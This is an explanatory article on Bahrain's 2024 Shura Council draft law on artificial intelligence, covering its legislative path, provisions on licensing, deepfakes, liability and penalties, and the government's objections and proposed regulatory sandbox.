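# Bahrain's 2024 draft law on artificial intelligence

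## What the Shura Council approved in April 2024

On 28 April 2024, the Shura Council, the upper chamber of Bahrain's parliament, approved a 38-article draft law on artificial intelligence. The draft would require licences for AI work, create a supervisory body called the AI Unit, and punish misuse with fines and prison. It was still only a members' proposal (a law that members of one chamber suggest), so the council passed it to the government, which had to turn it into a bill before parliament could debate and pass it. On 11 October 2026, the Gulf Daily News, in *AI legislation ‘must keep pace with technological changes’* (2026), still described an AI law as "under debate by Bahrain's legislators".

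### From a members' proposal to a law

Bahrain's parliament, the National Assembly, has two chambers of forty members each. The King appoints the members of the Shura Council, and voters elect those of the Council of Representatives. English-language texts from Bahrain often use "Parliament" for the elected chamber alone, so a report that legislation is going "to Parliament" after a Shura vote usually means it is going to the Council of Representatives.

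The constitution of 2002 sets out the main stages of lawmaking. The Shura Council's bylaw, which appears in English as the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Legislative Decree No. (55) of 2002* (2024), supplies much of the detail. A proposal that starts in the Shura Council takes this route:

1. One or more members, and at most five, sign the proposal and submit it to the council's chairman with a memorandum explaining its aims and constitutional basis.
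2. The chairman sends it to a committee, which reports on the idea and recommends that the council take it up, reject it or suspend consideration.
3. The council votes. If it agrees to consider the proposal, it refers the text to the government for drafting.
4. The government puts the text into the form of a bill and submits it to the Council of Representatives, within six months of the referral.
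5. The Council of Representatives accepts, amends or rejects the bill, which goes on to the Shura Council in every case.
6. The Shura Council debates and votes on the bill. If the chambers disagree twice, they meet in joint session to settle the matter.
7. The King ratifies the bill or returns it to parliament with reasons. After ratification the government publishes the law in the Official Gazette, and it normally takes effect one month later.

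The 2024 draft cleared the third stage on 28 April 2024. The vote at that stage is much looser than a vote on a bill. The committee gives its opinion on what the English version of the bylaw calls the "idea" of the proposal, and the council then decides whether to pursue it. With a bill, members discuss the general principles, vote on each article, and then vote on the whole, normally at least four days after the debate ends. The April 2024 approval therefore did not settle the wording of any definition or the size of any fine, and the Shura Council would have to vote on the AI text again, article by article, before it could become law.

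English-language reports of similar votes can easily obscure this. In June 2026 the Arabic-language newspaper Al-Bilad reviewed eight proposals by members from the Shura Council's latest session. Its article *"الشورى" يستعرض 8 اقتراحات بقوانين* (2026) reported that the council had approved "the permissibility of considering" four of them and referred them to the government. The Daily Tribune's *New Laws on Health, Energy and Digital Sectors Move Forward* described the same four votes as approval "in principle", though its headline called them "new laws". When the council backed a proposal on renewable energy, the Gulf Daily News wrote that members had approved "an amended draft law", but added that the government would write the text up as a full bill.

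The fourth stage also allows the government to forward a bill it does not want. The council's vote obliges the government to draft the bill by a constitutional deadline, but ministers do not have to support the result. The bylaw distinguishes bills that the government submits on its own account from those that members proposed and the government only put into words. When a bill reaches the floor of the Shura Council, the government has the right to speak immediately after the committee's spokesperson and before ordinary members. Darwish reported in *AI Regulation Bill Faces Pushback as Bahrain Eyes Practical Alternatives* that the government objected to this bill in a letter to Parliament, arguing that existing laws already served many of the draft's aims.

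Most proposals from members lapse at the end of the four-year legislative term, and a proposal also lapses if all its signatories leave the council. Neither rule applies once the Shura Council has approved a proposal and resolved to refer it to the government, so drafting continues.

### The sponsors and their reasons

Five members signed the AI proposal, the most the bylaw allows: Ali Al Shehabi, Jamal Fakhro, Jihad Al Fadhel, Mohammed Ali Hassan and Dalal Al Zayed. Al Shehabi, vice-chairman of the council's human rights committee, led the group.

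The Gulf Daily News reported on 1 March 2024 that the council would take up the proposal at its next session and, if members agreed, send it to committee, according to *Bahrain*, Jain's (2024) news summary for the legal publisher Lexis Middle East. An early account in the Daily Tribune, *Bahrain lawmakers urge caution in digital playground*, said the sponsors wanted people in Bahrain to program, process and develop AI responsibly and within the law, and thought that this called for strict controls. The controls were meant to protect, among other things, constitutional rights, the principles of Islam, national unity, public order and morality, health, the environment and cybersecurity. Some of the aims are common in technology regulation, but others, such as preventing sectarian incitement, come from Bahrain's wider law on speech and public order and help to explain why a proposal about a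 technology contained so many criminal offences.

At the time of the vote, Al Shehabi spoke mainly about crime. *Individuals exploiting AI technologies may face imprisonment and fines* (Mariya, 2024) reported his concern that people would use AI to tamper with voices, biometric data, official documents, audio and video. He also argued on commercial grounds that early rules were more urgent because Bahrain planned to bring AI-driven services into many sectors.

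Al Shehabi made the commercial argument in a later interview with the newspaper Al Ayam, which the Daily Tribune's *Bahrain’s proposed law to ensure safe tech development and drive innovation* summarised. He said many countries still lacked a legal framework for AI. He expected those that built one first, with protection for developers and companies as well as users, to lead in attracting AI firms and skilled people. He also saw AI as both a danger to children online and a possible way to protect them, since software can filter violent content and detect signs of bullying or sexual exploitation.

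He argued that AI would change jobs without abolishing human roles, and that the proposal would keep people in charge of decisions. The second point is less reassuring than he suggested, because a rule that a human must make certain decisions protects the people who make them but does little for a translator or a clerk whose employer buys software to do the same work.

### The committee's review

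The Committee on Legislative and Legal Affairs examined the proposal and recommended approval. Its chairwoman, Dalal Al Zayed, was one of the proposal's five sponsors, so the committee was not independent of the proposal.

According to Mariya, the committee consulted officials from the ministries or departments responsible for the interior, health, education, cabinet affairs, information, transport and telecommunications, industry and commerce, justice and Islamic affairs, and relations with parliament. The committee also asked for comments from the National Space Science Agency, Bahrain Polytechnic, the Information and eGovernment Authority, the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority and Tamkeen, the state's labour fund. Much of the executive had therefore seen the proposal before the vote. The press accounts do not report what these bodies answered, and the government's later letter makes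 it unsafe to assume official support.

Al Zayed called the review complex and challenging, and said implementing the law would be a pioneering step in the region. In the debate, she said AI was among the hardest subjects to legislate on because it keeps changing and is open to outside influence.

### The debate and vote of 28 April

The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Shura Council approves law to curb AI abuse* gives the fullest account of the sitting. None of the members it quoted opposed regulating AI, but they disagreed about whether Bahrain should do so on its own and what a law should cover.

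Bassam Albinmohamed made the main argument against going ahead. He agreed with the proposal's purpose but had reservations about carrying it out. He argued that legislators should first ask whether Bahrain produces AI or consumes it. A country of its size may have little bargaining power with the companies that supply the technology. He wanted Bahrain to act with other Gulf states that share its values, much as European Union members do.

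Al Shehabi and Albinmohamed both started from the fact that AI companies can choose where to do business. Al Shehabi expected clear national rules to attract them, but Albinmohamed doubted that a small market could make foreign suppliers accept its terms. Who is right depends on how much compliance would cost a supplier and how much the Bahraini market is worth to it, and neither man's reported remarks include figures for either. Albinmohamed's argument is strongest against the licensing scheme, since a foreign company that found a Bahraini licence too troublesome could stay away. It is weaker against the criminal offences, because a Bahraini court can punish a resident for faking an official's speech without cooperation from the company that made the software.

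Jameela Al Salman supported acting now, arguing that the race to regulate AI had already begun, but she was concerned about the penalties. She pointed out that harm from an AI system can result from several stages, and may depend on which sources the system processed and how it interpreted them. She wanted judges or regulators to assess the whole sequence and scale the punishment accordingly. This is a problem for any statute that fixes fines by type of offence, because the programmer, the data supplier and the user may bear very different shares of the blame.

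Redha Faraj raised a wider range of issues, including the collection and storage of data. He insisted that people must keep control in the most decisive areas of life, including healthcare, criminal justice and war. He also asked who should hold the rights when AI contributes to an invention or a patent, and urged the council to study AI's effect on employment and find solutions for the jobs it replaces. Patents and employment each have their own laws, and a statute on licensing and penalties is an awkward place to deal with either.

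According to Mariya, Fatima Al Kooheji raised a fourth concern, that the consequences for minors were unclear, and suggested awareness campaigns before the law was enforced. Teenagers have easy access to tools that alter pictures and voices, so a law against manipulated images could well apply to them.

The council then approved the proposal, though accounts of the vote differ. The Gulf Daily News called it unanimous, as did most later reports. The Daily Tribune wrote of "unanimous approval, save for the dissent" of Albinmohamed. Several of the reports of a unanimous vote follow the Gulf Daily News almost phrase for phrase and probably drew on it, so they add little independent support. The Daily Tribune's version is hard to dismiss as a slip because it names the dissenter and gives his reasons. Both accounts could be close to the truth, because under the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's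 text of the bylaw, a member who abstains counts neither for nor against, and a reporter might describe a vote with one abstention either way. The official minutes should settle the question, since the bylaw requires them to record how each member voted. Without them, the safest description is that the council approved the proposal with at most one member against.

The proposal then went to the government. The six-month period formally runs from the date of referral, but if counted from the day of the vote, it would have ended in late October 2024.

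### How the proposal came to be reported as a law

Much of the coverage, mainly through its headlines, gave the impression that Bahrain now had an AI law. The Daily Tribune announced that the council "approves law", and Lexis Middle East's *Bahrain* (2024) used the same phrase in its headline, though its summary correctly referred to a draft. The Gulf Daily News first referred to "a new standalone law" and only later explained that the government had yet to draft it as "proper legislation".

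Secondhand accounts emphasised the approval more than the steps that remained. HyScaler's *Bahrain Pioneers AI Regulation with New Standalone Law* (2024), a technology company's blog post of 29 April, called the text groundbreaking and changed the prison terms reported by the Gulf Daily News from "no less than three years" to a maximum of three years. Mariya opened by saying that Bahrain had approved "a new law" and listed its penalties as though they were about to apply, while noting that drafting and referral to Parliament were still to come.

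The most authoritative version of the mistake appeared in a guest post about AI regulation in the Gulf on a blog of the Law Library of Congress in Washington. In the post, *FALQs*, Al-Khalifa wrote that Bahrain had taken significant steps "by enacting the region's first comprehensive AI law" and described the articles as duties and prohibitions already in force. But the next paragraph reported that the bill had gone to the government for formal drafting and then to parliament, which contradicts the claim that it had been enacted. The post is useful for learning what the proposal contains, but unreliable on its legal status.

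Translation probably contributed to the confusion. Arabic has separate terms for a members' proposal (*iqtirah bi-qanun*), a bill (*mashru' qanun*) and a law (*qanun*), while English-language reports tend to use "draft law" for the first two and sometimes shorten it to "law". A company that relied on the Library of Congress post would conclude that it needed a licence from the AI Unit before selling an AI system in Bahrain, but the April 2024 vote created neither the licence nor the unit.

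## What the draft would require, forbid and punish

The 2024 draft has seven chapters. This account follows Al-Khalifa's English summary for the Law Library of Congress, not the Arabic original. Her mistake about the draft's legal status does not affect her description of its contents, but a summary can leave out a definition or an exception that changes how an article works. Press reports add details that she omits, chiefly the penalty for each offence.

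### Sector rules and general duties

Article 8 would require ministers to regulate the use of AI in their own sectors. It covers surgery, radiology, early prediction of disease, diagnosis and treatment, as well as education, engineering, tourism, sport, the media, the courts and science. Al-Khalifa mentions no standards for any of these fields, so a hospital or broadcaster would not know what it could do until its minister issued rules.

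The minister in charge of the law would have six months from its issue to publish by-laws, which HyScaler said would classify programs, processors and high-risk systems. The Cabinet would draw up a detailed AI strategy, according to Darwish. Leaving detail to by-laws lets officials adjust the rules as the technology changes, but the Shura Council approved prison terms and fines before anyone had settled which systems count as high-risk.

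The draft would also place general duties on people who program, process or develop AI in Bahrain. The Daily Tribune, reporting before the vote, listed accuracy, security, scope for upgrades, peaceful use, and respect for Islam, national unity and public morality. AI work would have to comply with Bahraini law and international agreements on AI, with an exception for classified material. The duty of accuracy would need a threshold, because even a carefully built system that generates text will sometimes be wrong. Engineers can measure how often a system gives a wrong answer, but they have no comparable test for harm to national unity.

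### Banned uses

Article 9 contains three bans on altering images and words:

- Paragraph 1 bans "uploading or installing personal images" that damage someone's reputation or dignity.
- Paragraph 2 bans manipulating or altering speeches, official statements and written communications.
- Paragraph 3 bans modifying, editing or tampering with text, sound or pictures related to a person without that person's explicit consent.

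The Daily Tribune wrote "assemble" where Al-Khalifa wrote "installing". Both words may translate the Arabic noun *tarkib*, which can mean either. "Assemble" makes more sense in a ban on composite pictures, such as a person's face on someone else's body.

In Al-Khalifa's summary, only the first ban depends on harm. The third depends on consent and, read literally, would cover a newspaper that used AI to shorten an interview without asking the person interviewed. The second depends on neither harm nor consent, so altering an official statement would break the rule even if the result deceived nobody. The Daily Tribune applied the words "without consent" to speeches and official statements too. Under that wording, an official could authorise an edited recording, but a critic would still need permission to make one.

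Article 12 bans decisions about human life, personal liberty or bodily integrity that rest solely on an AI system. For example, a judge could not jail a defendant based only on a computer's risk score. A judge who also studied the file and reached the same answer would comply. A judge who signed whatever the software recommended would apparently comply too, since Al-Khalifa describes no minimum human contribution. This leaves Article 12 weaker than the human control that Redha Faraj called for in the Shura Council debate.

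In the interview that The Daily Tribune summarised, Al Shehabi, the lead sponsor, described a further ban on dangerous uses of AI that are difficult to control, including uncontrolled robots and autonomous systems.

### The AI Unit and its licences

Article 15 would create an AI Unit to monitor compliance, make rules on the safety of AI systems and penalise violations. HyScaler reported that the unit would belong to a ministry still to be named and that its inspectors would have judicial authority. Al Shehabi said the unit could investigate and gather evidence, and that developers and users would have to report incidents and breaches to it.

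One body would therefore write safety rules, decide who may work under them, investigate breaches and fine offenders. This could suit a small country with few AI specialists, but it makes an independent appeal more important. Al-Khalifa describes an appeal for applicants refused a licence but mentions none for a company that the unit has fined or stripped of its licence. Bahrain's general administrative law might provide one.

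Articles 18 to 20 would require a licence to program, process, develop or sell AI systems, but they do not list ordinary use. A shop that used a foreign chatbot to answer customers would therefore need no licence. The line between using and processing is unclear, because "process" could cover a company that feeds its own records into software it has bought. The government later complained that the draft does not clearly define "processor".

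The licence requirement would also apply regardless of how dangerous a system is, at least in Al-Khalifa's summary, so a spam filter and a system that steers a lorry would need the same permission. The by-laws' classification of high-risk systems could lead to lighter treatment for harmless software, but no reported provision requires this.

### Compensation for damage

Under Article 21, a person who suffers damage from the programming, processing or development of AI could claim compensation from the programmer, processor or developer. Under Article 22, the owner of a robot or electronically programmed machine would be liable for damage it causes, unless the damage resulted from an external cause beyond the owner's control. According to The Daily Tribune's report of the vote, victims could claim even if several people share responsibility.

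Under Article 22, if a delivery robot injured a pedestrian because of a programming error, the company that owned the robot could not escape liability just by showing that it had maintained the robot properly. The company would have to persuade a court that the programmer's error was an external cause, or pay the pedestrian and try to recover the money from the programmer. The rule helps victims, who can usually find a machine's owner more easily than the programmer who made the error.

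Sellers would need a licence, but Al-Khalifa does not list them among those liable under Article 21. If a foreign developer sold software through a Bahraini dealer, a victim might have a clear claim only against the developer.

### The penalties

The AI Unit could impose administrative penalties, but only a court could impose criminal ones. The amounts are in Bahraini dinars (BD), each worth about 2.66 US dollars. Al-Khalifa cites Articles 23 to 29 as a group for the prison terms and fines, so the penalties for individual offences in the table come from Mariya. The other entries come from Al-Khalifa.

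| Type | Conduct or circumstance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Any violation | Warning to stop within a set time |
| Administrative | Violation by a licence holder | Loss of the licence |
| Administrative | First violation | Fine of up to BD100 a day, BD10,000 in total |
| Administrative | Repeat within three years | Fine of up to BD200 a day, BD10,000 in total |
| Criminal | Using AI for decisions that require human intervention or assessment | Fine of up to BD1,000 |
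| Criminal | Programming or processing AI to infringe privacy, personal freedom or social values | Fine of up to BD2,000 |
| Criminal | Using AI to discriminate, or for a purpose other than the intended one | Fine of up to BD2,000 |
| Criminal | Unauthorised use of robots | Fine of BD2,000 to BD5,000 |
| Criminal | Programming, processing or developing AI without a licence | Fine of BD1,000 to BD10,000 |
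| Criminal | Tampering with official speeches, or using AI for deception, manipulation or malice | Up to three years in prison, a fine of BD5,000 to BD20,000, or both |
| Criminal | Deliberately using AI to incite unrest, political disturbance, sabotage or terrorism | At least three years in prison |
| Criminal | Attempting any of the offences (Art. 31) | Up to half the maximum for the completed offence |
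| Criminal | Conviction for any of the offences (Arts. 32–33) | Possible confiscation of the devices, programs and tools used, subject to the rights of innocent third parties |
| Criminal | Offence in a company's name or for its benefit, through its employees' acts, consent, concealment or gross negligence (Arts. 32–33) | Up to double the fine for the company; for a repeat, possible dissolution or temporary or permanent closure |

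The daily fines would have limited force because they are capped at BD10,000, about 26,500 dollars. A company would reach the cap after 100 days at the maximum rate of BD100 a day for a first violation, or after 50 days at BD200 a day for a repeat. The AI Unit could still revoke a licence, which would be a serious threat to a local developer but not to someone who never had one. The Daily Tribune described the administrative penalties as applying to "licensed violators", so the unit might have to leave unlicensed developers to the courts.

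Press reports appear to disagree about the heaviest penalties. The Gulf Daily News reported at least three years in prison or a fine of up to BD2,000. According to Lexis Middle East, it had given the same figures on 1 March 2024, before the committee's review. Al-Khalifa gives a maximum of three years and fines of up to BD20,000. Mariya's list explains most of the difference. Tampering and deception carry up to three years, and incitement to unrest carries at least three. The Gulf Daily News seems to have combined the minimum sentence for incitement with the maximum fine for much less serious offences.

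The sources still conflict on the longest prison sentence. Al-Khalifa's summary suggests that it is three years, but Mariya and HyScaler both report three years as the minimum for incitement. Both can be true only if every sentence for incitement is exactly three years. The article numbers do not settle this, because Al-Khalifa does not match sentences to individual articles. Mariya's and HyScaler's accounts are similar enough that they may share a source. The most likely explanation is that Al-Khalifa gave the maximum for the ordinary offences and left out the most serious one.

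There is better evidence that the highest fine on an individual would be BD20,000. Mariya and Al-Khalifa agree on that figure, and The Daily Tribune also gave it before the vote. The newspaper's later report gave a range of "BD5,000 to BD2,000", which Lexis Middle East repeated. A missing zero would explain why the maximum in that range is lower than the minimum. A company could be fined up to double the individual maximum, or BD40,000.

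Other amounts differ between The Daily Tribune's early account and the reports from April. The maximum fine for unlicensed development is BD5,000 in the early account and BD10,000 in the April reports. The early account also gives a fine of up to BD10,000 for AI systems that make life-altering decisions, while Mariya gives BD1,000 for using AI to make decisions that need a human. The committee may have changed the fines, or one account may be wrong. If Mariya's figures are right, developing AI without a licence would risk a fine ten times as large as letting AI make a decision that needs a human.

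### A student, a hospital and a satirist

The draft might cover a student in Manama who trains a small model on a laptop to recognise handwritten numbers, because she has developed an AI system in the ordinary sense of the words. Al-Khalifa writes that "entities" would need a licence, which might mean only organisations, but Mariya describes the offence without that limit. If the offence covers individuals, the student would face a fine of at least BD1,000, about 2,660 dollars. Neither account mentions an exemption for coursework, research or small systems. Even an unfinished project could count as an attempt, with a fine of up to BD5,000.

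A prosecutor would probably ignore a student who built a model without a licence, and the by-laws might exempt her. Until they did, a cautious university would have reason to seek a licence before letting students build anything. A classmate who downloaded a finished model from abroad and only used it would need no permission. The licensing rule therefore burdens people learning to make the technology most, which works against Al Shehabi's hope of attracting AI companies and skilled people.

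A hospital that buys software to look for tumours on X-rays would not need a licence just to use it. The supplier would need one to sell it, though the government later argued that the draft would apply only to entities based in Bahrain. If the hospital adjusted the software with its own patients' scans, it might become a processor or developer and need a licence too. The hospital would also have to follow any rules the health minister made under Article 8.

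Article 12 would allow the hospital to use the software as a second opinion, because a radiologist who examines each scan and decides on treatment is not relying solely on AI. It could forbid the hospital from letting the software clear scans it classifies as normal without a doctor looking at them. A missed tumour can be fatal, so a court could treat the automatic clearance as a decision about life or bodily integrity. If a patient were harmed, Article 21 would place responsibility on the software's makers. Article 22 could also make the hospital responsible, as owner, if the software were part of a programmed machine such as a scanner, but would apply less clearly to a program on an ordinary office computer.

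A satirist who used AI to edit a minister's speech so that the minister appeared to make an absurd promise could be punished even if he labelled the video as a joke. Article 9(2) bans altering speeches and official statements, and Al-Khalifa describes no exception for parody, journalism or labelled material. On Mariya's figures, the satirist could be imprisoned for up to three years, fined between BD5,000 and BD20,000, or both. The court could also confiscate his computer. A website that commissioned the video could face double the fine, and could be closed permanently for a second offence.

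An actor who put on a wig and performed the same joke would fall outside these provisions, although other Bahraini laws on speech might apply. The camel would be unlikely to deceive anyone in either version, but the provisions as reported depend on the tool used, not on whether the audience believed what it saw.

### Privacy and dissent

*AI in Bahrain*, an analysis from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, called the proposed framework promising, at least on the surface, for data privacy and ethical uses of AI. It also reported "significant concern" that the framework could strengthen the state's ability to suppress dissent. The analysis does not identify who holds this concern or examine the draft's individual articles, but the satirist's case shows how the problem could arise.

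In the draft's defence, its sponsors wanted to protect constitutional rights and freedoms, and Al Shehabi emphasised privacy, human rights and personal security. A fake recording of the interior minister announcing a curfew could cause panic, and a fabricated intimate picture can ruin a private person's life. The offence of inciting unrest requires deliberate use of AI, and a court would have to convict before anyone went to prison.

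These are good reasons to punish harmful deception, but they do not justify a ban on every alteration of an official speech. The requirement of deliberate use would help someone whose video caused a disturbance by accident, but it would do little for an organiser who used an AI-made poster to call people to a peaceful protest, because the organiser meant people to come and a prosecutor could describe the protest as a political disturbance.

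The Daily Tribune's report of the vote says the draft would punish people who design software that "promotes division among people". This raises a similar difficulty, because the offence could cover both a program built to spread sectarian abuse and one that analysed public jobs and found that employers treated one sect worse than another. A court would need a definition to separate the two, and the published accounts do not give one.

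The penalties also fit poorly with the sponsors' emphasis on personal rights. In Mariya's list, programming AI to invade someone's privacy would bring a fine of up to BD2,000 and no prison term, while tampering with an official speech could bring three years in prison. The heavier penalty also covers deception and malice, so it could apply when the victim of a fake is a private person. But the reported wording would not require proof of either when someone alters an official's speech.

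The Wilson Center's concern is therefore well founded for Article 9(2) and the offences of unrest and division, but much weaker for the ban on degrading personal images and the limits on automated decisions. This judgement rests on the wording, since no court has applied the draft. The law would keep most of its protection if it punished only fakes intended to deceive and exempted parody and news reporting. The Daily Tribune's *Deepfake Offence Proposal Returned for Further Study* describes a later proposal on deepfakes that was narrower in one respect, because it would punish people who falsified recordings or pictures only if they also shared them.

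## The government's case against a separate AI law

The government objected to the draft law in a letter to Parliament, arguing that Bahrain could refine its existing laws and test new technology under supervision. The fullest account of the letter is Darwish's article in The Daily Tribune, which paraphrases it and quotes only a few of its terms.

The article is undated, but the letter probably dates from late 2024. The six months allowed for drafting ended around late October. Baker McKenzie's *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws* (2024), last reviewed on 31 December, describes the draft's new authority, penalties and compensation in almost the same words as Darwish. The law firm probably took the wording from the newspaper, though both could have copied an earlier text.

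### Overlap with existing laws

The government named four laws that it thought gave enough protection against data misuse, injury and online crime: the Personal Data Protection Law (2018), the Cybercrime Law (2014), the Electronic Communications and Transactions Law (2018) and the Civil Code (2001). It argued that a second set of rules for the same conduct could cause confusion. Its main example was Article 57 of the data protection law, which already lets people claim compensation when someone mishandles their data.

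The example is accurate but narrow. Article 57 of *Law No. (30) of 2018 with Respect to Personal Data Protection Law* (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018) covers damage caused by processing a person's own data. The victim claims mainly against the "data controller", who decides why and how to process the data. If a bank's software exposed a customer's records, the customer could sue the bank under Article 57, but not the company that wrote the software. Article 21 of the draft law would give the customer a claim against the programmer or developer.

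Article 15 of the same law overlaps more clearly with the draft. It requires written permission before anyone automatically processes biometric data to verify identity, links certain files held for different purposes, or uses video recording for surveillance. Processing without permission carries up to a year in prison, a fine of BD1,000 to BD20,000, or both. An office that wants face recognition at its entrance already needs a kind of licence, and the maximum fine is twice the one reported for unlicensed development under the draft. The data protection authority can also impose daily fines at ten times the draft's rates. Requiring a second permit from the AI Unit for such systems would add paperwork, and the penalty for not having it would be weaker than the existing one.

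The government also had a good case on faked recordings, since a fraudster who cloned a company director's voice to obtain a payment could already go to prison. The Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Law No. (60) of 2014 on Information technology crimes* (2014) punishes people who alter computer data so that false information passes as true. The maximum is ten years in prison if the data belong to a government body. For other data, the prosecution must show that the change was likely to cause harm. Other articles punish computer fraud and the distribution of pornographic content, and Article 23 applies the ordinary penalty to any other crime committed with a computer.

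On official speeches, the existing offence is better drafted than the proposed one. Article 7 of the Cybercrime Law requires intent to use false data as if they were correct, so a satirist who labelled his edited video as a joke would have a strong defence, whereas Article 9(2) of the draft, as reported, would give him none. It is less clear whether a downloaded copy of a minister's speech still counts as data belonging to the government.

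The Ministry of Legal Affairs' *Electronic Communications and Transactions Law* (2018) adds little to the government's case. It covers programs that act without human review, which it calls "electronic agents". Under Article 14, if an airline's chatbot sells a ticket, neither side can escape the contract merely because no employee checked the sale. A customer who makes a typing error and has no chance to correct it may, under certain conditions, withdraw the mistaken part. These rules concern contracts, records and signatures, and would not help someone injured by a machine or treated unfairly by a program.

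### Injury, bias and unlicensed development

The Civil Code at least partly covers injuries caused by robots. The Daily Tribune reported a road accident case in which the High Civil Court relied on Articles 158 and 175 of the Code. Article 158 lets victims claim from those responsible for an accident, and Article 175 makes a vehicle's owner liable as its legal custodian.

Wafa Janahi, who teaches civil law at the University of Bahrain, applied similar reasoning to robots. In *The Legal Status of intelligent Robotics and the Liability of the Operator*, Janahi (2024) concluded that Bahraini law should treat even a robot with some autonomy as a thing that requires special care. The law would presume fault by the operator, meaning the person or company that controls the robot and uses it for their own benefit or to serve customers. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would not have to prove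 that the operator had been careless.

Janahi's approach largely duplicates Article 22 of the draft and could also conflict with it. If a restaurant rented a robot waiter that scalded a customer, Janahi's approach would make the restaurant liable because it controlled the robot, while the draft would make the rental company liable because it owned it. The two could then dispute liability in court, the sort of confusion the government had warned about.

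Janahi's study did not cover manufacturing defects. Someone harmed by bad programming who sued the programmer under the Civil Code's general rule would normally have to prove fault, while Al-Khalifa's summary of Article 21 mentions no such requirement. Janahi also recommended compulsory insurance and legislation on making and operating robots. The journal accepted her article in 2021, so she was not responding to the draft, but the article suggests that a lawyer could find the present rules workable and still want new ones.

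The government's case is weaker on bias. Suppose a transport company uses a program to plan bus routes from anonymous passenger counts. The program cuts services to districts where most residents belong to one sect, because poor services there have kept passenger numbers low. The data protection law does not apply, since the program uses no information about identifiable people. Nobody has falsified data or made a disputed contract. A resident could sue under the Civil Code, but she would have to prove that the company's fault caused her a loss. The draft's fine of up to BD2,000 for using AI to discriminate might apply, but a bus company could probably afford it.

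The data protection law is more useful when a program is used to evaluate an individual. Under Article 22, a person can demand reconsideration of a fully automated decision about his or her work, finances, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The right does not apply to decisions made to enter or perform a contract if the company has suitable safeguards, such as hearing the person's view. A bank could rely on that exception for many loan applications. The law also exempts public security work by the interior ministry and other security bodies, so it would not restrict a police program that scored suspects. Article 12 of the draft AI law could stop the police from detaining someone based on the score alone.

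None of the four laws requires permission simply to develop AI. The closest rule, Article 6 of the Cybercrime Law, punishes people who make or trade tools designed mainly for hacking and related crimes, if they intend to commit such a crime. The government's overlap argument therefore does not answer the sponsors' case for general licensing. A stronger objection would have been that a person who builds a harmless model should need no licence, but Darwish does not report the government making it.

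Amending existing laws could fill some of these gaps. Parliament could, for instance, extend Article 22 of the data protection law to more decisions, or prohibit discrimination whether or not a computer is involved. The amendments would need to address AI specifically. The Gulf Daily News described amendments to the electronic transactions law that dealt with electronic identity and the legal weight of electronic records. These changes would not help the bus passengers.

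### Unclear terms

The government complained that the draft did not make clear whether a "processor" was a person, a machine or both. Published accounts of the draft support the complaint. Al-Khalifa lists the processor among those who must pay compensation, so it must be a person or company. HyScaler lists processors alongside programs and high-risk systems as things that by-laws would classify, which suggests equipment. Because the draft threatens people with fines and prison, it should make clear whether a processor is a machine or the person who owns it.

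The data protection law defines a data processor as a person, other than an employee, who processes personal data on a controller's behalf. The draft could use similar wording, though it would need to cover people who process data for themselves.

The government also considered the definition of "user" too narrow because, in Darwish's paraphrase, it left out imported devices and vehicles. Devices and vehicles are not normally users, so the government may have meant that the definition missed people who use AI built into imported products, such as a driver whose car steers itself. After an accident, a court would need to know whether the driver, the importer or the manufacturer had duties under the law.

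Both problems weaken the draft, because its penalties depended on the missing definitions. They justify rewriting the definitions but do not show that Bahrain should have no AI law. The government was responsible for turning the proposal into a properly drafted bill.

### AI supplied from abroad

The government said the draft would apply only to entities based in Bahrain and so could leave international AI activities unregulated. It contrasted this with the data protection law, which covers some companies abroad. Under Article 2, that law applies to a foreign company that processes data "by using means situated in the Kingdom", unless the data are only passing through. Such a company must appoint a representative to carry out its obligations in Bahrain.

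This wider reach may not help someone harmed by a foreign chatbot's advice. Suppose a mother in Bahrain asks a chatbot how much medicine to give a six-year-old and follows a dangerous answer. The company has no office in Bahrain and runs the chatbot on servers abroad. On the government's reading, the draft would not apply to the company. The data protection law might apply if a court accepted that the mother's phone was a means "situated in the Kingdom". But its Article 57 compensates people for damage from the processing of their personal data, and here the damage came from bad medical advice, which she could have requested without identifying anyone.

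The government was right that the draft's scope was too narrow, but the law it offered for comparison would probably not help this family either. A wider AI law could give them a claim, although they might still struggle to collect money from a company with no assets in Bahrain. Joint Gulf action, which Bassam Albinmohamed argued for in the Shura Council, could help because a group of countries would have more influence over a foreign supplier.

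This objection is also hard to reconcile with the argument about overlap. The draft's limited reach would leave little unprotected if existing laws already regulated AI well enough, but if foreign AI could escape regulation, Bahrain needed more than those laws. The government could still hold both views by arguing that the law was unnecessary and, if parliament wanted one anyway, badly designed.

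### The Cabinet's role and the need for research

The government wanted the Cabinet to set broad directions for AI and leave the details to specialised bodies, which it said would be more flexible and efficient than a detailed Cabinet strategy. This is sensible, since a Cabinet is poorly suited to deciding how to test medical software. But the drafters could easily have met this objection by asking the Cabinet for a shorter document, because the draft already left sector rules to individual ministers and safety rules to the AI Unit.

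The government called for technical studies of AI's benefits and risks, especially in data processing, decision-making and ethics. It also said that most countries still relied on general policies instead of strict rules.

That was a fair description of Bahrain's larger neighbours. Al-Khalifa lists two non-binding documents from the United Arab Emirates, a set of ethics guidelines from 2022 and an AI charter from June 2024. Saudi Arabia published ethical principles in 2023 and guidelines on generative AI in 2024. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the Emirates' approach as mostly "regulation-free", although one of Dubai's financial free zones had added AI rules to its data protection regime. The European Union was the main exception, with a binding AI law that entered into force in August 2024.

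Bahrain had good reason to study licensing before adopting it, although other countries' caution does not prove that waiting is wise. Nobody had published an estimate of how many developers would need a licence, what it would cost them or which accidents it would prevent. The case for delay is weaker for malicious fakes, because the harm from a forged intimate picture is already clear. Darwish mentions no deadline for the studies and no body responsible for them, so the proposal could have postponed legislation indefinitely.

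### The proposed regulatory sandbox

Instead of strict rules, the government suggested a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new technology under supervision and with looser requirements. This would help officials refine the rules while the industry grew.

Darwish gives no detailed design, but such schemes usually follow similar steps. A company applies to a regulator with a product and a test plan. The regulator may limit the number of customers and the length of the trial, require insurance or human supervision, and relax particular rules. It then uses the results to decide whether the company may continue, must change the product or should stop. For example, a hospital could test software that reads X-rays while a radiologist checks every scan, and the health minister could use the error rate to write a permanent rule.

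A sandbox may itself need legislation, because an official cannot normally excuse a company from a statute without legal authority. The United Arab Emirates passed a law for this purpose in 2018. According to Al-Khalifa, it lets the Cabinet grant interim licences for innovative projects, including AI projects, that no legislation covers. The Cabinet can set conditions and temporarily exempt a project from federal laws.

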